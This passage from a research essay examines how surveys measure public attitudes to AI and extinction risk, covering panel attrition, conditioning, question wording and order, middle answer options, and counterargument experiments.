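The method assumes that mistakes are equally common in every interview and that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. Someone who remembers their last answer and repeats it to seem consistent breaks the second assumption. The method also assumes that a person's first view affects their third only through their second. Suppose an AI incident frightens a woman shortly before her second interview, and she has calmed down by the third. Because her first and third answers agree, the method treats the second as a mistake, although her fear was real. This is a serious drawback for studying reactions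 to safety news, many of which may be brief.

### Whether people have an opinion to change

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about why people's answers change so much between interviews. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) traces the dispute to Philip Converse, who concluded in 1964 that many people have no meaningful opinion on public policy. Converse had data from three interviews with the same Americans. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, people's first answers predicted their third answers about as well as they predicted their second. This is the pattern in the top row of the table above. Converse inferred that a minority held a fixed view and the rest answered more or less at random.

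If Converse's account holds for AI, polls contain a lot of noise. Suppose 40 per cent of people have no view on whether AI could end humanity and in effect toss a coin. Half of them will give a different answer next time, so gross change will be at least 20 per cent even if nobody learns anything about AI. Net change would still reflect shifts in real views, because the coin tosses roughly cancel out, but it would understate them. If concern rose by ten points among the 60 per cent with real views, the poll would show a rise of six.

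Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions were to blame, and that people's views looked stable after a statistical correction for error. Someone asked about "concern" over AI may think of homework in March and killer robots in September, and give two different answers without having changed their mind about either. If Achen is right, pollsters should ask clearer questions and more of them. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed in 2008 that averaging several questions on a subject makes people's views look much more stable. *Measuring attitudes towards AI*, a paper by researchers at LMU Munich, describes a six-question scale that would allow this kind of averaging for AI.

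John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that people hold conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer with whichever come to mind. Someone with six worrying thoughts about AI and four reassuring ones, who answers according to the first that occurs to them, will say "concerned" 60 per cent of the time and has a 48 per cent chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of giving different answers in two interviews. After a week of news about an escaped AI system, the worrying thoughts come to mind more easily, and the chance of answering "concerned" may rise to 80 per cent. A poll that week would correctly find more people concerned, and a poll two months later might correctly find that the increase had gone.

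Freeder and colleagues tested these explanations by looking at which people gave stable answers. If vague questions were the main cause of instability, everybody's answers should be about equally unstable. In one survey, 475 Americans answered the same four questions on economic policy in 1972 and 1976, and the researchers averaged each person's answers for each year to reduce error. The correlation between the two years was 0.88 among people who knew which presidential candidate was further to the left on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who got all four wrong or didn't know. Freeder and colleagues found similar results in later American and British surveys and concluded that the opinions themselves were unstable. They think that on many issues only 20 to 40 per cent of the public hold stable views. They don't claim that knowing the candidates' positions makes people's views stable,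 since people who already care about an issue may learn where the candidates stand.

Most people probably can't yet say where the parties stand on AI, so this result suggests that answers about AI will be less stable than answers about taxes. They may become more stable as politicians take sides. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives on YouGov's extinction question could be an early sign of this, but YouGov would have to re-interview the same people to find out.

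In 2020, the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey studied whether changes in people's answers last, using 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of Americans three times between 2006 and 2014. Most of the changes were either mistakes or short-lived. Lasting change was somewhat more common among young people and on high-profile issues. AI is a high-profile issue, and the largest recent rise in concern in Pew's polls is among adults under 30, so lasting change is more plausible on AI than on most subjects.

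### Panel studies of attitudes to AI

Few panel studies have followed the public's attitudes to AI, and most of those provide little evidence about fear of catastrophe. In one of the most detailed, a Dutch study called *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of a commercial respondent pool five times. They asked about ChatGPT in the last four surveys, between January and October 2023. People who had heard of ChatGPT rated whether it would make society worse (1) or better (7).

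| 2023 survey | Average rating | Had heard of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 3.58 | 56% |
| March–April | 3.32 | 73% |
| July–August | 3.54 | 84% |
| September–October | 3.59 | 88% |

The average fell by a quarter of a point in spring and had recovered by autumn. A newspaper could have reported growing pessimism from the first two surveys alone, or growing optimism from the last three. The group being averaged also grew, because people joined it as they heard of ChatGPT. When Dubèl and colleagues took each person's previous rating into account, they found a slight trend towards more favourable views.

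Earlier ratings predicted later ones well. In the simplest version of Dubèl and colleagues' model, someone who was one standard deviation more favourable than average in one survey was about 0.75 standard deviations more favourable in the next. Most people had known about ChatGPT for less than a year, so even new opinions about AI seem not to be purely random. However, they don't report how many people moved in each direction, so the gross change is unknown.

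Dubèl and colleagues also compared people's attitudes with the news they were likely to have seen. To estimate each person's exposure, they classified sentences about ChatGPT in 2,056 Dutch news articles as negative, neutral or positive, and combined the results with how often the person used each outlet. People with more exposure to news about ChatGPT were more likely to learn that it existed, but exposure to negative coverage had no detectable effect on their ratings. This is some evidence against the idea that news coverage drives attitudes to AI. But the researchers knew only which outlets people usually read. The share of negative sentences also fell during the year, so there was little alarming news whose effect they could test.

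*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) does report gross change, in an audience at Harvard. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a short talk that advanced AI threatens human extinction, then discussed the argument with Greg Kestin, a physicist. Before and after the event, audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 29 chose a higher range after the event, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

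Gross change was therefore 39 per cent, while the share who put the risk at 40 per cent or more rose only from 57 to 65 per cent. Mistakes can't easily explain the result, because they should push about as many people down as up. Even if all six downward moves and six of the upward ones were mistakes, 23 people, a quarter of the group, would still have moved up. Those who had known little about the subject moved most, with nine of 15 going up and none going down. Two of the ten who called themselves experts went down and none went up.

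There is little reason to expect the same from the public, because these people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already around 50 per cent before it began. Nobody answered twice without hearing the talk, so some of the rise may come from people giving the answer they thought was expected. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and say that anonymous polling reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. They didn't ask again a month later, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

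Other researchers are following larger groups. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes an American study that surveyed mainly AI users every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. WorkAI's *AI transforms work in Finland* presents a study of 2,109 Finnish workers, and WorkAI (2026) announced a fourth round of interviews with them. Another Finnish study, *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (2025), found that people became more positive about AI when technology made them feel more connected to others. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of people in six European countries, found that those with more political trust, especially in the European Union, were more positive about AI. In the Netherlands, de León, Wan and colleagues (2024) have started a study with six planned rounds,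 described in *AlgoSoc Longitudinal Effects panel*.

| Study | Interviews | People (share kept) | What it reports about change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubèl and colleagues | 5, to October 2023 | 2,216 to 1,128 (51%) | Average views of ChatGPT almost unchanged |
| Kestin and Soares | 2, on one evening in March 2026 | 129 to 89 (69%) | Gross change of 39% |
| Annenberg | 2, February–July 2026 | 1,330 to 1,241 (93%) | Average change within persons |
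| Henestrosa | 6, September 2024–July 2025 | 1,007 to 514 (51%) | Share using AI up from 76% to 89% |
| WorkAI | 4, to April 2026 | 2,109 to 1,437 (68%) | Fourth-round results due during 2026 |
| *A four-wave longitudinal study* | 4, 2021–2024 | 1,226 | What accompanies changes in attitude |
| Koivula and colleagues | 3 | 8,806 | How trust relates to attitudes |
| de León and colleagues | 6 planned | 3,921 in the first | No change yet to report in 2024 |

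Several other studies resemble panel studies but don't track how individuals change. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), described as a "two-wave" study, finds that the Swiss became less willing to accept AI in four of seven kinds of decision between early 2022 and summer 2023. But it compares the two surveys as separate samples, so it shows only net change. The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey excludes people who have taken part before (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2024). Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf surveys a new sample of about 1,600 Germans every six months. The big household studies, which have re-interviewed the same families for years, would be ideal, but they have rarely asked individuals about AI, according to Gnambs, Griese and Zinn (2025) in *The Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)*. No British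 panel study appears to have published results on worry about AI risk.

Several common claims are therefore untested. There seems to be no published figure for how many members of the public have become more worried since 2023 that AI could end humanity, or how many have become less worried. Nobody has shown that the people who were liberals in 2023 are the ones who grew more worried, or that people who first worry about their jobs go on to worry about extinction. It is also unknown how long individuals stay worried.

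Pew could answer some of these questions about general concern from interviews it has already done. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) found only two AI topics that appeared in three of four Pew surveys between 2021 and 2024. One was the balance of excitement and concern. Pew drew its December 2022 and August 2023 samples from largely the same pool, so it could match many people's answers and find out how many changed during the 14-point jump between those dates. At least 14 per cent of people must have changed their answer, and the figure could be much higher.

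### Who drops out

Panel studies lose participants, sometimes quickly. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes an American study of consumer confidence that surveyed 1,999 volunteers from an online platform in September 2026. Four weeks later 70.0 per cent of them took part again, and four weeks after that 51.8 per cent did.

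The main danger is that the people who drop out differ from those who stay. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes a small example. Researchers interviewed 23 people about AI in museums in 2023, but only 19 remained in the study by 2026. One of those who dropped out had been among the strongest critics of AI, so the group may have seemed more accepting partly because that person left.

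Drop-out could also explain much of the rise in AI use in Henestrosa's data. About 766 of the 1,007 people in the first survey used AI, and 241 did not. In the sixth there were 459 users and 55 non-users. The figures would be the same if nobody had started or stopped using AI, but 60 per cent of the users and 23 per cent of the non-users had stayed in the study. Henestrosa's notes list non-users who didn't intend to start among the exclusions, so the researchers may have removed some of the non-users who left. Many people probably did take up AI that year, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

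People's experience of the survey also affects whether they come back. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) estimates the risk that a member of a respondent pool will first skip a survey at the third invitation. The risk was 12 per cent for some kinds of member and 56 per cent for others, depending on factors such as the length of earlier surveys and whether the person had enjoyed the last one. Someone who finds AI dull or upsetting may not enjoy a long questionnaire about it.

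Researchers can deal with part of the problem by comparing the answers of people who return for the second interview with the answers those same people gave in the first. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people are concerned about AI at first. Sixty per cent of them return, but only 45 per cent of the others do. That leaves 312 concerned people and 216 others, so even if nobody has changed their mind, the share who are concerned will appear to have risen from 52 to 59 per cent. The false rise disappears when researchers count only those 528 people in both interviews, because 59 per cent of them were concerned the first time too.

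This comparison doesn't help if people drop out because their views have changed. People who have become alarmed about AI since the first interview may be more likely to agree to a second than people who have lost interest. The researchers will then overestimate the share of people whose concern has grown, and they won't be able to detect the error from the first interviews.

### The effect of being interviewed

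Panel conditioning is the effect of earlier interviews on later answers. A person who answers 20 questions about the dangers of AI may start to notice the subject in the news and, as a result, be more worried at the next interview. The museum researchers thought their yearly interviews could have had this effect, and that people might also have rehearsed a neat story about how they had changed.

People can also learn to make an interview shorter. Dubèl and colleagues removed respondents who said in one survey that they had heard of ChatGPT and in a later one that they hadn't. A few may have forgotten, but others may have worked out that saying "no" let them skip questions.

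The Dutch data suggest that a passing mention in a survey often makes little impression. Of 466 people who had not heard of ChatGPT in early 2023, 62 per cent said a couple of months later that they still hadn't, although the first survey had asked them about it by name. A long interview about human extinction would probably be more memorable. Neither the Dutch study nor the museum study measured how much the interviews changed people's attitudes.

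Researchers can measure conditioning by putting the same questions to a fresh sample at the later date. Suppose concern rises from 52 to 57 per cent among 700 people who return for a second interview, while concern is 53 per cent in a fresh sample of 1,000. The four-point gap could come from conditioning, or from drop-out that weighting has failed to correct. It could also be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 4.8 points even before weighting. Researchers would need several thousand people in each group to detect a conditioning effect of two or three points.

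The AIMS researchers avoid conditioning by never surveying the same person twice, but this means they can't observe gross change. A pollster with a large respondent pool can measure both by asking a random half of its members about AI in January and all of them in July. The two halves are alike apart from the January interview, so if everyone invited in July takes part, any difference between their July answers beyond the margin of error measures conditioning. The pollster can also count how many people in the half interviewed twice changed their answers.

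## Experiments on wording, answer options and question order

Changes to a questionnaire can make public opinion appear to shift when it hasn't. Pollsters can measure this effect with a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of a question, or the same questions in a different order. Because the halves differ only by chance, any gap between their answers that is too large to be explained by chance comes from the questionnaire.

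Such experiments are cheap to run. Pew Research Center (2026) randomly assigned each respondent in its February 2026 AI survey to one of two forms of the questionnaire. But halving a sample makes the results less precise. In a poll of 1,000 people, the gap between the halves has a margin of error of about 6.2 points, so the pollster will often miss a four-point effect. If the wording changes between two polls, an effect of that size is enough to produce a false headline about rising concern.

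### How words and earlier questions affect answers

In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering a survey question into four steps. People interpret the question, recall relevant thoughts, form a judgement from them, and match it to one of the answers offered. Few people have a ready-made view on whether AI does more harm than good, so their answer depends on what they happen to recall. A question about deepfakes a minute earlier makes deepfakes easier to recall, which psychologists call priming.

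Changing a single word can greatly change a poll's results. In a 1940 experiment, 62 per cent of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent said it should forbid them. The two answers amount to the same policy, but "forbid" sounds harsher.

Earlier questions can also make people try to be consistent. In 1948, 37 per cent of Americans said the United States should let in reporters from communist countries and allow them to report freely. The figure was 73 per cent among people who had just been asked whether communist countries should let in American reporters. Most of them had said yes, and they apparently felt obliged to give the same answer about communist reporters.

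Sometimes an earlier question pushes answers the other way. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), the classic collection of such experiments, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe asking whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Sixty-one per cent said yes when this question came first, compared with 48 per cent when it followed a question about abortion in the case of a serious defect in the baby. Not wanting another child may have looked like a weak reason next to a medical one.

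Asking people about cancer detection before asking about AI in general could make their general answers more favourable, because they have medicine in mind, or less favourable, because they have already given AI credit for medicine and now judge its other uses. The direction of the effect is hard to predict without an experiment.

These examples are famous partly because the effects are so large. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) analyses a Facebook survey, on subjects other than AI, that asked its questions in random order. A question's position had little effect on the answers. In about 10 per cent of possible question pairs, there was some sign that one question affected the next, but even these results depended on how the researchers paired the questions. Only about 30 per cent of the surveys were complete enough to use. Order probably makes little difference to most questions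 but a large difference to a few closely related ones, and questions in AI polls are often closely related.

### What people think "AI" means

Pollsters describe AI in different ways. In January 2023, Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9 per cent of respondents expected it to do more good than harm, 41 per cent expected more harm, and 46 per cent expected equal amounts. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 Americans a similar question without that description. Forty-eight per cent expected more good, 31 per cent expected more harm, and 19 per cent expected equal amounts.

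Describing AI as computers that think for themselves may well have made people imagine a hostile machine, as Rethink Priorities suggests. But the description can't be the whole explanation, because the two polls also differed on a question with almost the same wording. Monmouth found that 55 per cent of respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while Rethink Priorities found 70 per cent. Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents through Prolific, whose members are probably more used to AI than most people, and it also offered more levels of good and harm to choose from. Without a split ballot, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from each difference.

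Rethink Priorities also reworded a YouGov question about pausing some AI research. YouGov had tried three versions, and support ranged only from 58 to 61 per cent. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. Another included a short statement against a pause, and found 60 per cent in favour and 21 per cent opposed. Rethink Priorities' version said that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and found 51 per cent support and 25 per cent opposition. Rethink Priorities attributes the lower support to its more neutral wording. That is plausible, but YouGov's opposing statement seems to have had little effect, so differences between the samples may account for some of the gap.

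Ipsos and Pew also got conflicting results in 2025. Ipsos asked Americans whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and they were almost evenly split. Pew asked about AI in daily life and found that five times as many people were mainly concerned as mainly excited. For Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, researchers repeated one of the polls with 500 adults and used AI-assisted interviews to ask what respondents had been thinking of. They concluded that people had different things in mind when they judged "AI". That would explain the contradiction, since people choose which products to use, while AI in daily life includes things other people do with it. But the interviews didn't measure how much each wording changes the answers.

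Some researchers deliberately mix their terms for AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a survey of 1,099 Americans that refers to "robots/AIs", "AI systems", "LLMs" and "chatbots" in different questions, and argues that this variety makes its conclusions more robust. The conclusions do depend less on any one label, but because the terms appear in different questions, the survey can't show whether people worry more about robots than about chatbots. Testing that would require asking randomly assigned groups the same question with only the label changed.

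### A middle answer

The answer options matter as much as the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American probability-sample surveys. In Pew's survey, 37 per cent chose the middle answer and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Gallup also offers a middle answer, and 9 per cent of its respondents were positive. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer, and 34 per cent of its respondents expected more good than harm.

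| Survey, 2026 | Negative | Middle answer | Positive | Negative minus positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 52% | 37% | 9% | 43 points |
| Gallup, May | 39% | 52% | 9% | 30 points |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 55% | Not offered | 34% | 21 points |

Answers in the other two surveys in the comparison were also more negative than positive. In the Ipsos poll, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent "extremely good". In an earlier wave of the Annenberg survey, from February and March, 42 per cent expected a negative impact and 17 per cent a positive one (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

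A middle answer can change the percentages without changing which side is larger. If people's attitudes lie on a scale from very hostile to very enthusiastic, the answer options determine where a pollster cuts the scale. Without a middle answer there is one cut, and people who lean slightly one way count the same as people with strong views. A middle answer adds a second cut, and the people between the two cuts choose it. Both outer groups shrink, but if far more people are on the hostile side, the negative group will still be larger with almost any reasonable pair of cuts.

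Schuman and Presser found that offering a middle answer usually drew 10 to 20 per cent of people and left the balance among the rest about the same. On AI, a middle answer seems to draw more people from the positive side. If Gallup and Quinnipiac had asked the same people about the same thing, the share choosing harm would have fallen from 55 per cent without a middle answer to 39 per cent with one, so about seven in ten would have stayed with harm. The share choosing good would have fallen from 34 to 9 per cent, so only about a quarter would have stayed with good. This suggests, but only tentatively, that optimism about AI is weaker than pessimism, because Gallup asks what AI does now, Quinnipiac asks what it will do in people's daily lives, and the two pollsters use different interview methods.

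The order of the answers may also affect the results. Pew Research Center (2026) always puts "equally concerned and excited" last, so a researcher can't use the data to estimate how the results would change if that answer came first. Pew varies the order of the other two answers and records which order each person saw, so a researcher could measure the effect of that order.

A middle answer can also make a change over time look larger. Most of Pew's 14-point rise in concern between 2022 and 2023 came from people moving away from the middle answer. Some of them may already have leaned towards concern in 2022. If so, they would have chosen concern in both years had there been no middle answer, and the measured rise would have been smaller.

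Roser's title, *No matter how you ask*, is an overstatement if it includes questions about particular uses of AI. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 Americans, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45 per cent agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35 per cent that it would make life worse. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked about medical advances in April 2025, 59 per cent expected more good than harm and 24 per cent more harm than good. The subject also mattered in YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of volunteers in spring 2026. It found that 46 per cent expected AI to have negative effects on society and 31 per cent positive ones, but 31 per cent expected positive effects on their own lives and 28 per cent negative ones. Changing the answer options only changes where the scale is divided, whereas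 changing the subject can change where people place themselves on it. For recent general questions about AI and society, the finding that negative views outnumber positive ones seems reliable.

### Questions about extinction

Wording matters even more when pollsters ask about the end of humanity. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute found that 76 per cent of voters believed AI could eventually pose such a threat. Both questions ask only about a possible threat. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a September poll that asked about "risk", and about two thirds saw a moderate one. That spring, 45 per cent had told YouGov they were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Jain's *25% of voters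 think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that even fewer, 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters, thought this likely.

These polls were taken on different dates, but the same spread appears within a single month. The figures in the next table all come from YouGov and Rethink Priorities in or around April 2023.

| Question about AI and extinction | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
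| YouGov: concern that AI could end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| YouGov: likelihood, no time limit | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities: likelihood within 50 years | At least moderately likely | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities: likelihood within ten years | At least moderately likely | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities: most likely cause of extinction | AI, from a list | 4% |

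A journalist could have used these results to report either that nearly half of Americans feared extinction from AI or that hardly any did. Much of the difference is reasonable, because people can believe that AI will end humanity one day but not within ten years. Rethink Priorities also points out that "concerned" can mean that people think extinction is probable, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. To measure anxiety more directly, it asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and 72 per cent said only a little or not at all.

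People might also hide such fears to avoid seeming foolish, so Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 per cent, close to the 9 per cent who said they thought so themselves, so few people seem to have been hiding their view.

Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans how concerned they were that a technology would cause the end of the human race, and 41 per cent were concerned. When YouGov asked about AI a month later, 45 per cent were concerned. Because AI is a technology, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The gap is within the margin of error of about five points, so the true figures could be equal. It is also possible that many people don't think of AI when they hear "technology", especially in a survey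 that also covers smartphones, television and social media, as the earlier one did.

These polls differ in sample, date and preceding questions as well as wording, so comparing them is not an experiment, and the gaps between their results don't measure the effect of wording.

AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, ran a randomised wording experiment in 2023, though on experts rather than the public. Each participant got one of three questions about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. One version set a limit of 100 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer to each was 5 or 10 per cent, so wording made little difference to the typical expert's answer. All three versions asked for a percentage, so the experiment didn't test the effect of changing the answer format.

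The answer format can greatly change the probabilities the public gives. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked educated members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 5 per cent when they had to give a percentage, but about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they had to give odds. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may pick a small whole number such as 5 on a percentage scale, while odds encourage people to think in thousands or millions. The experts and experienced forecasters in the same project are probably less affected by the format, because they have thought about such probabilities before. A public estimate of 5 per cent therefore means very little by itself, and a shift from 5 to 7 per cent means even less.

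### One questionnaire from start to finish

YouGov published 30 questions from its spring 2026 survey. The one about AI ending the human race came last, so any of the 29 before it could have affected the answers.

The survey opened with a list of feelings about AI. It then covered AI's effects on society and on people's own lives (questions 2 to 5), trust in AI (6), regulation (7 and 8), personal use (9), and jobs and productivity (10 to 12). Respondents next compared AI's abilities with those of professionals, both now and in ten years (13 and 14). After answering questions about their own work, including whether they might lose their job to AI (15 to 21), they said whether AI would become more intelligent than people (22).

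The next question was the most likely to prime fear. YouGov asked how concerned people were about ten possible harms, drawn at random for each person from a list of 15 that included harmful weapons, manipulation of human behaviour and a decline in human oversight. Questions 24 to 26 were about conscious AI, and 27 and 28 were about who is to blame when AI helps to defame people or encourages self-harm. Just before the extinction question, people said whether they trusted military leaders or AI systems more to decide on the use of deadly force.

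By then, respondents had spent several minutes thinking about powerful machines and harm, which could easily have raised their concern about extinction. But the other harms could also have lowered it by contrast, since extinction may have seemed far-fetched after deepfakes. While 63 per cent were very concerned about deepfakes, only 18 per cent were very concerned about extinction. YouGov also left 55 questions out of its published results, so readers don't know what else respondents were asked or at what point in the interview.

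YouGov could test part of this with data it already has. It chose at random which harms to show each respondent, so about two thirds of the 1,099 respondents were asked about harmful weapons. If they were more concerned about extinction than the rest, the question about weapons must have primed them. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about eight points after weighting, so the test would detect only a large effect. It also couldn't measure the effect of the list as a whole, because everybody saw ten harms.

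The opening list of feelings seems to have done little to bias answers to the next question, on AI's effect on society. The list might have made those answers more negative, since its three most popular choices were "cautious", "concerned" and "skeptical". The share expecting positive effects was 32 per cent in August 2025 (YouGov) and 26 per cent in January 2026 (YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026), when the question was the first published item, and 31 per cent in spring 2026, when it followed the list. The rise from January to spring could be chance, but it gives no sign that the list made answers more negative.

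### When order creates a false trend

A biased question can still measure a trend. If the preceding questions add *b*₁ points to the true share *x*₁ at the first date and *b*₂ points to *x*₂ at the second, the poll will report a change of

(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + (*b*₂ − *b*₁).

When the order stays the same, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are often about equal and cancel out. If a list of harms raises measured concern by five points in both years, each year's figure is five points too high, but the change between them is still correct. If the pollster adds the list only in the second year, concern will appear to rise by five points even though nobody has changed their mind.

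Keeping the question order the same doesn't fully protect comparisons over time, because an earlier question can affect later answers differently at different times. Schuman and Presser showed this when they repeated the experiment with questions about communist reporters in 1980.

| Support for letting in communist reporters | 1948 | 1980 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked first | 37% | 55% | +18 points |
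| Asked after the question on American reporters | 73% | 75% | +2 points |

A pollster who always asked the question first would have reported a large rise in tolerance, while one who always asked it second would have reported almost none, even though neither changed their method. A pollster who switched from asking it second to asking it first would have reported an 18-point fall. Something similar could happen in polls about AI. A question about autonomous AI agents probably brought little to mind for most people in 2023, but after a year of news about such agents, it could make people much more worried when they answer the next question.

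Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people telling Quinnipiac that they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. A change in the preceding questions may have affected this rise. In 2025, Quinnipiac asked about harm and good just after asking how often people used AI tools and what for. In 2026, it no longer asked about use beforehand, and had added questions on how excited and how concerned people were about AI and whether it was developing faster than they had expected. Eighty per cent had therefore just said that they were concerned, and some may have wanted their next answers to be consistent. Not asking about use first could also have raised the share expecting more harm, because those questions reminded people of what AI had done for them.

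If the new question order added five points, the true rise was only six, not far above the margin of error of about 4.7. But the order is unlikely to explain most of the rise. In 2026, a question about trust in AI-generated information came directly after the three new questions, and the answers hardly changed from 2025. Gallup also found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose eight points over roughly the same period. Quinnipiac's 11-point figure may be somewhat too high, but the share it measured probably did rise.

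A change in wording between the same two polls was more serious. In 2025 Quinnipiac asked about AI in "medical advances", and 59 per cent expected more good than harm. In 2026 it asked about "health care", and the share was 43 per cent. Quinnipiac's press release rightly doesn't compare the two figures, but a reader with both polls could easily report a fall of 16 points. The questions on daily life and education kept their wording, and the share expecting more good than harm fell by four and five points. If opinion on medicine fell by about as much, the new wording accounts for the other 11 or 12 points. The wording may have mattered because "medical advances" already sounds like a good thing and "health care" may remind Americans of insurance claims.

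Pollsters who change a questionnaire can keep their results comparable over time by using a split ballot that year, giving half of the sample the old version and half the new one. If the new version produces a figure four points higher, the pollster can subtract four points from later results before comparing them with earlier ones. With about 1,400 respondents, this correction has a margin of error of about five points, so it is more useful when the change has a large effect.

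### Changing sides after a counterargument

Pollsters can also test how firmly people hold a view by asking for their opinion, presenting an argument for the other side, and asking again. A March 2017 poll asked Americans whether all private health plans should have to cover maternity care. Of those who said yes, 28 per cent changed their answer after hearing that some people would then pay for benefits they don't use. Of those who said no, 43 per cent changed theirs after hearing that, without the rule, policies with maternity care would become unaffordable for some women.

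In American polls from 1973 to 2018 that tested 287 counterarguments, an average of 38 per cent of people abandoned their first answer when given one. The figure ranged from 2 to 86 per cent, and it includes people who switched to "don't know" or refused to answer when asked again. More than half of the polls' topics concerned health care, so the average is only a rough guide to AI.

A sponsor can take advantage of this by arguing with only one side. Suppose 60 per cent of people support a pause in AI development and 40 per cent oppose it. The pollster tells the supporters that a pause would delay new medicines, and 38 per cent of them switch sides. Support drops to 37 per cent. If the pollster also tells the opponents that some scientists fear a catastrophe, and 38 per cent of them switch too, support comes out at 52 per cent. Most of the drop to 37 per cent therefore comes from giving an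 argument to only one side.

Such switching, like other wording effects, is relevant to the dispute over whether people have real opinions to change. Rethink Priorities worried that its own questions might produce "pseudo-opinions" on a subject most respondents had hardly considered. The opposing view, in line with Zaller and Feldman's account, is that people are ambivalent and the wording affects which of their conflicting thoughts comes to mind.

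The University of Wisconsin–Madison's survey shows that many people hold conflicting views. Seventy per cent of Americans agreed that AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 52 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones. Allowing for rounding, at least 21 per cent must have agreed with both. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter agreed both that AI would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed" and that it would let humanity go beyond its current limits.

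The pattern of switching partly supports this reply. In the 287 cases, people switched less on familiar subjects such as retirement and, on weaker evidence, when they had described their view as strong. They switched more with each further argument they heard. People answering at random would have no reason to behave like this. But people also switched more in online polls than in telephone interviews, by about 14 points in one analysis. Conflicting beliefs can't easily explain that difference, and some people online may have been clicking through the questions.

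If people are ambivalent about AI, a real rise in concern may reverse as soon as something reminds them of its benefits. A pollster can check for this by presenting counterarguments to both concerned and unconcerned respondents in every poll. If concern rises from 50 to 60 per cent but a larger share of concerned respondents change their minds after hearing the same counterargument as before, some of the new concern is probably weakly held.

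## Experiments that show people news about AI risk

Researchers can also randomly assign some people to see an article, warning or video about AI risk and others to see a different text or nothing, then ask everyone the same questions and compare the groups' answers. The experiment on the accusation against Tony Cornish used the same method. Unlike a trend in repeated polls or people's own reports of change, this comparison can isolate the effect of one piece of news.

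A pilot study by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had no random comparison group. Participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about such risks, and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Both figures come from asking people whether their views had changed, which can greatly overstate change. Comparing the participants with a random group who hadn't read the material would have shown how much it raised concern.

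### Headlines about extinction

Some critics of AI companies argue that warnings about human extinction distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim with three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants saw five headlines, each with a sentence or two of text, about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group that saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for every subject.

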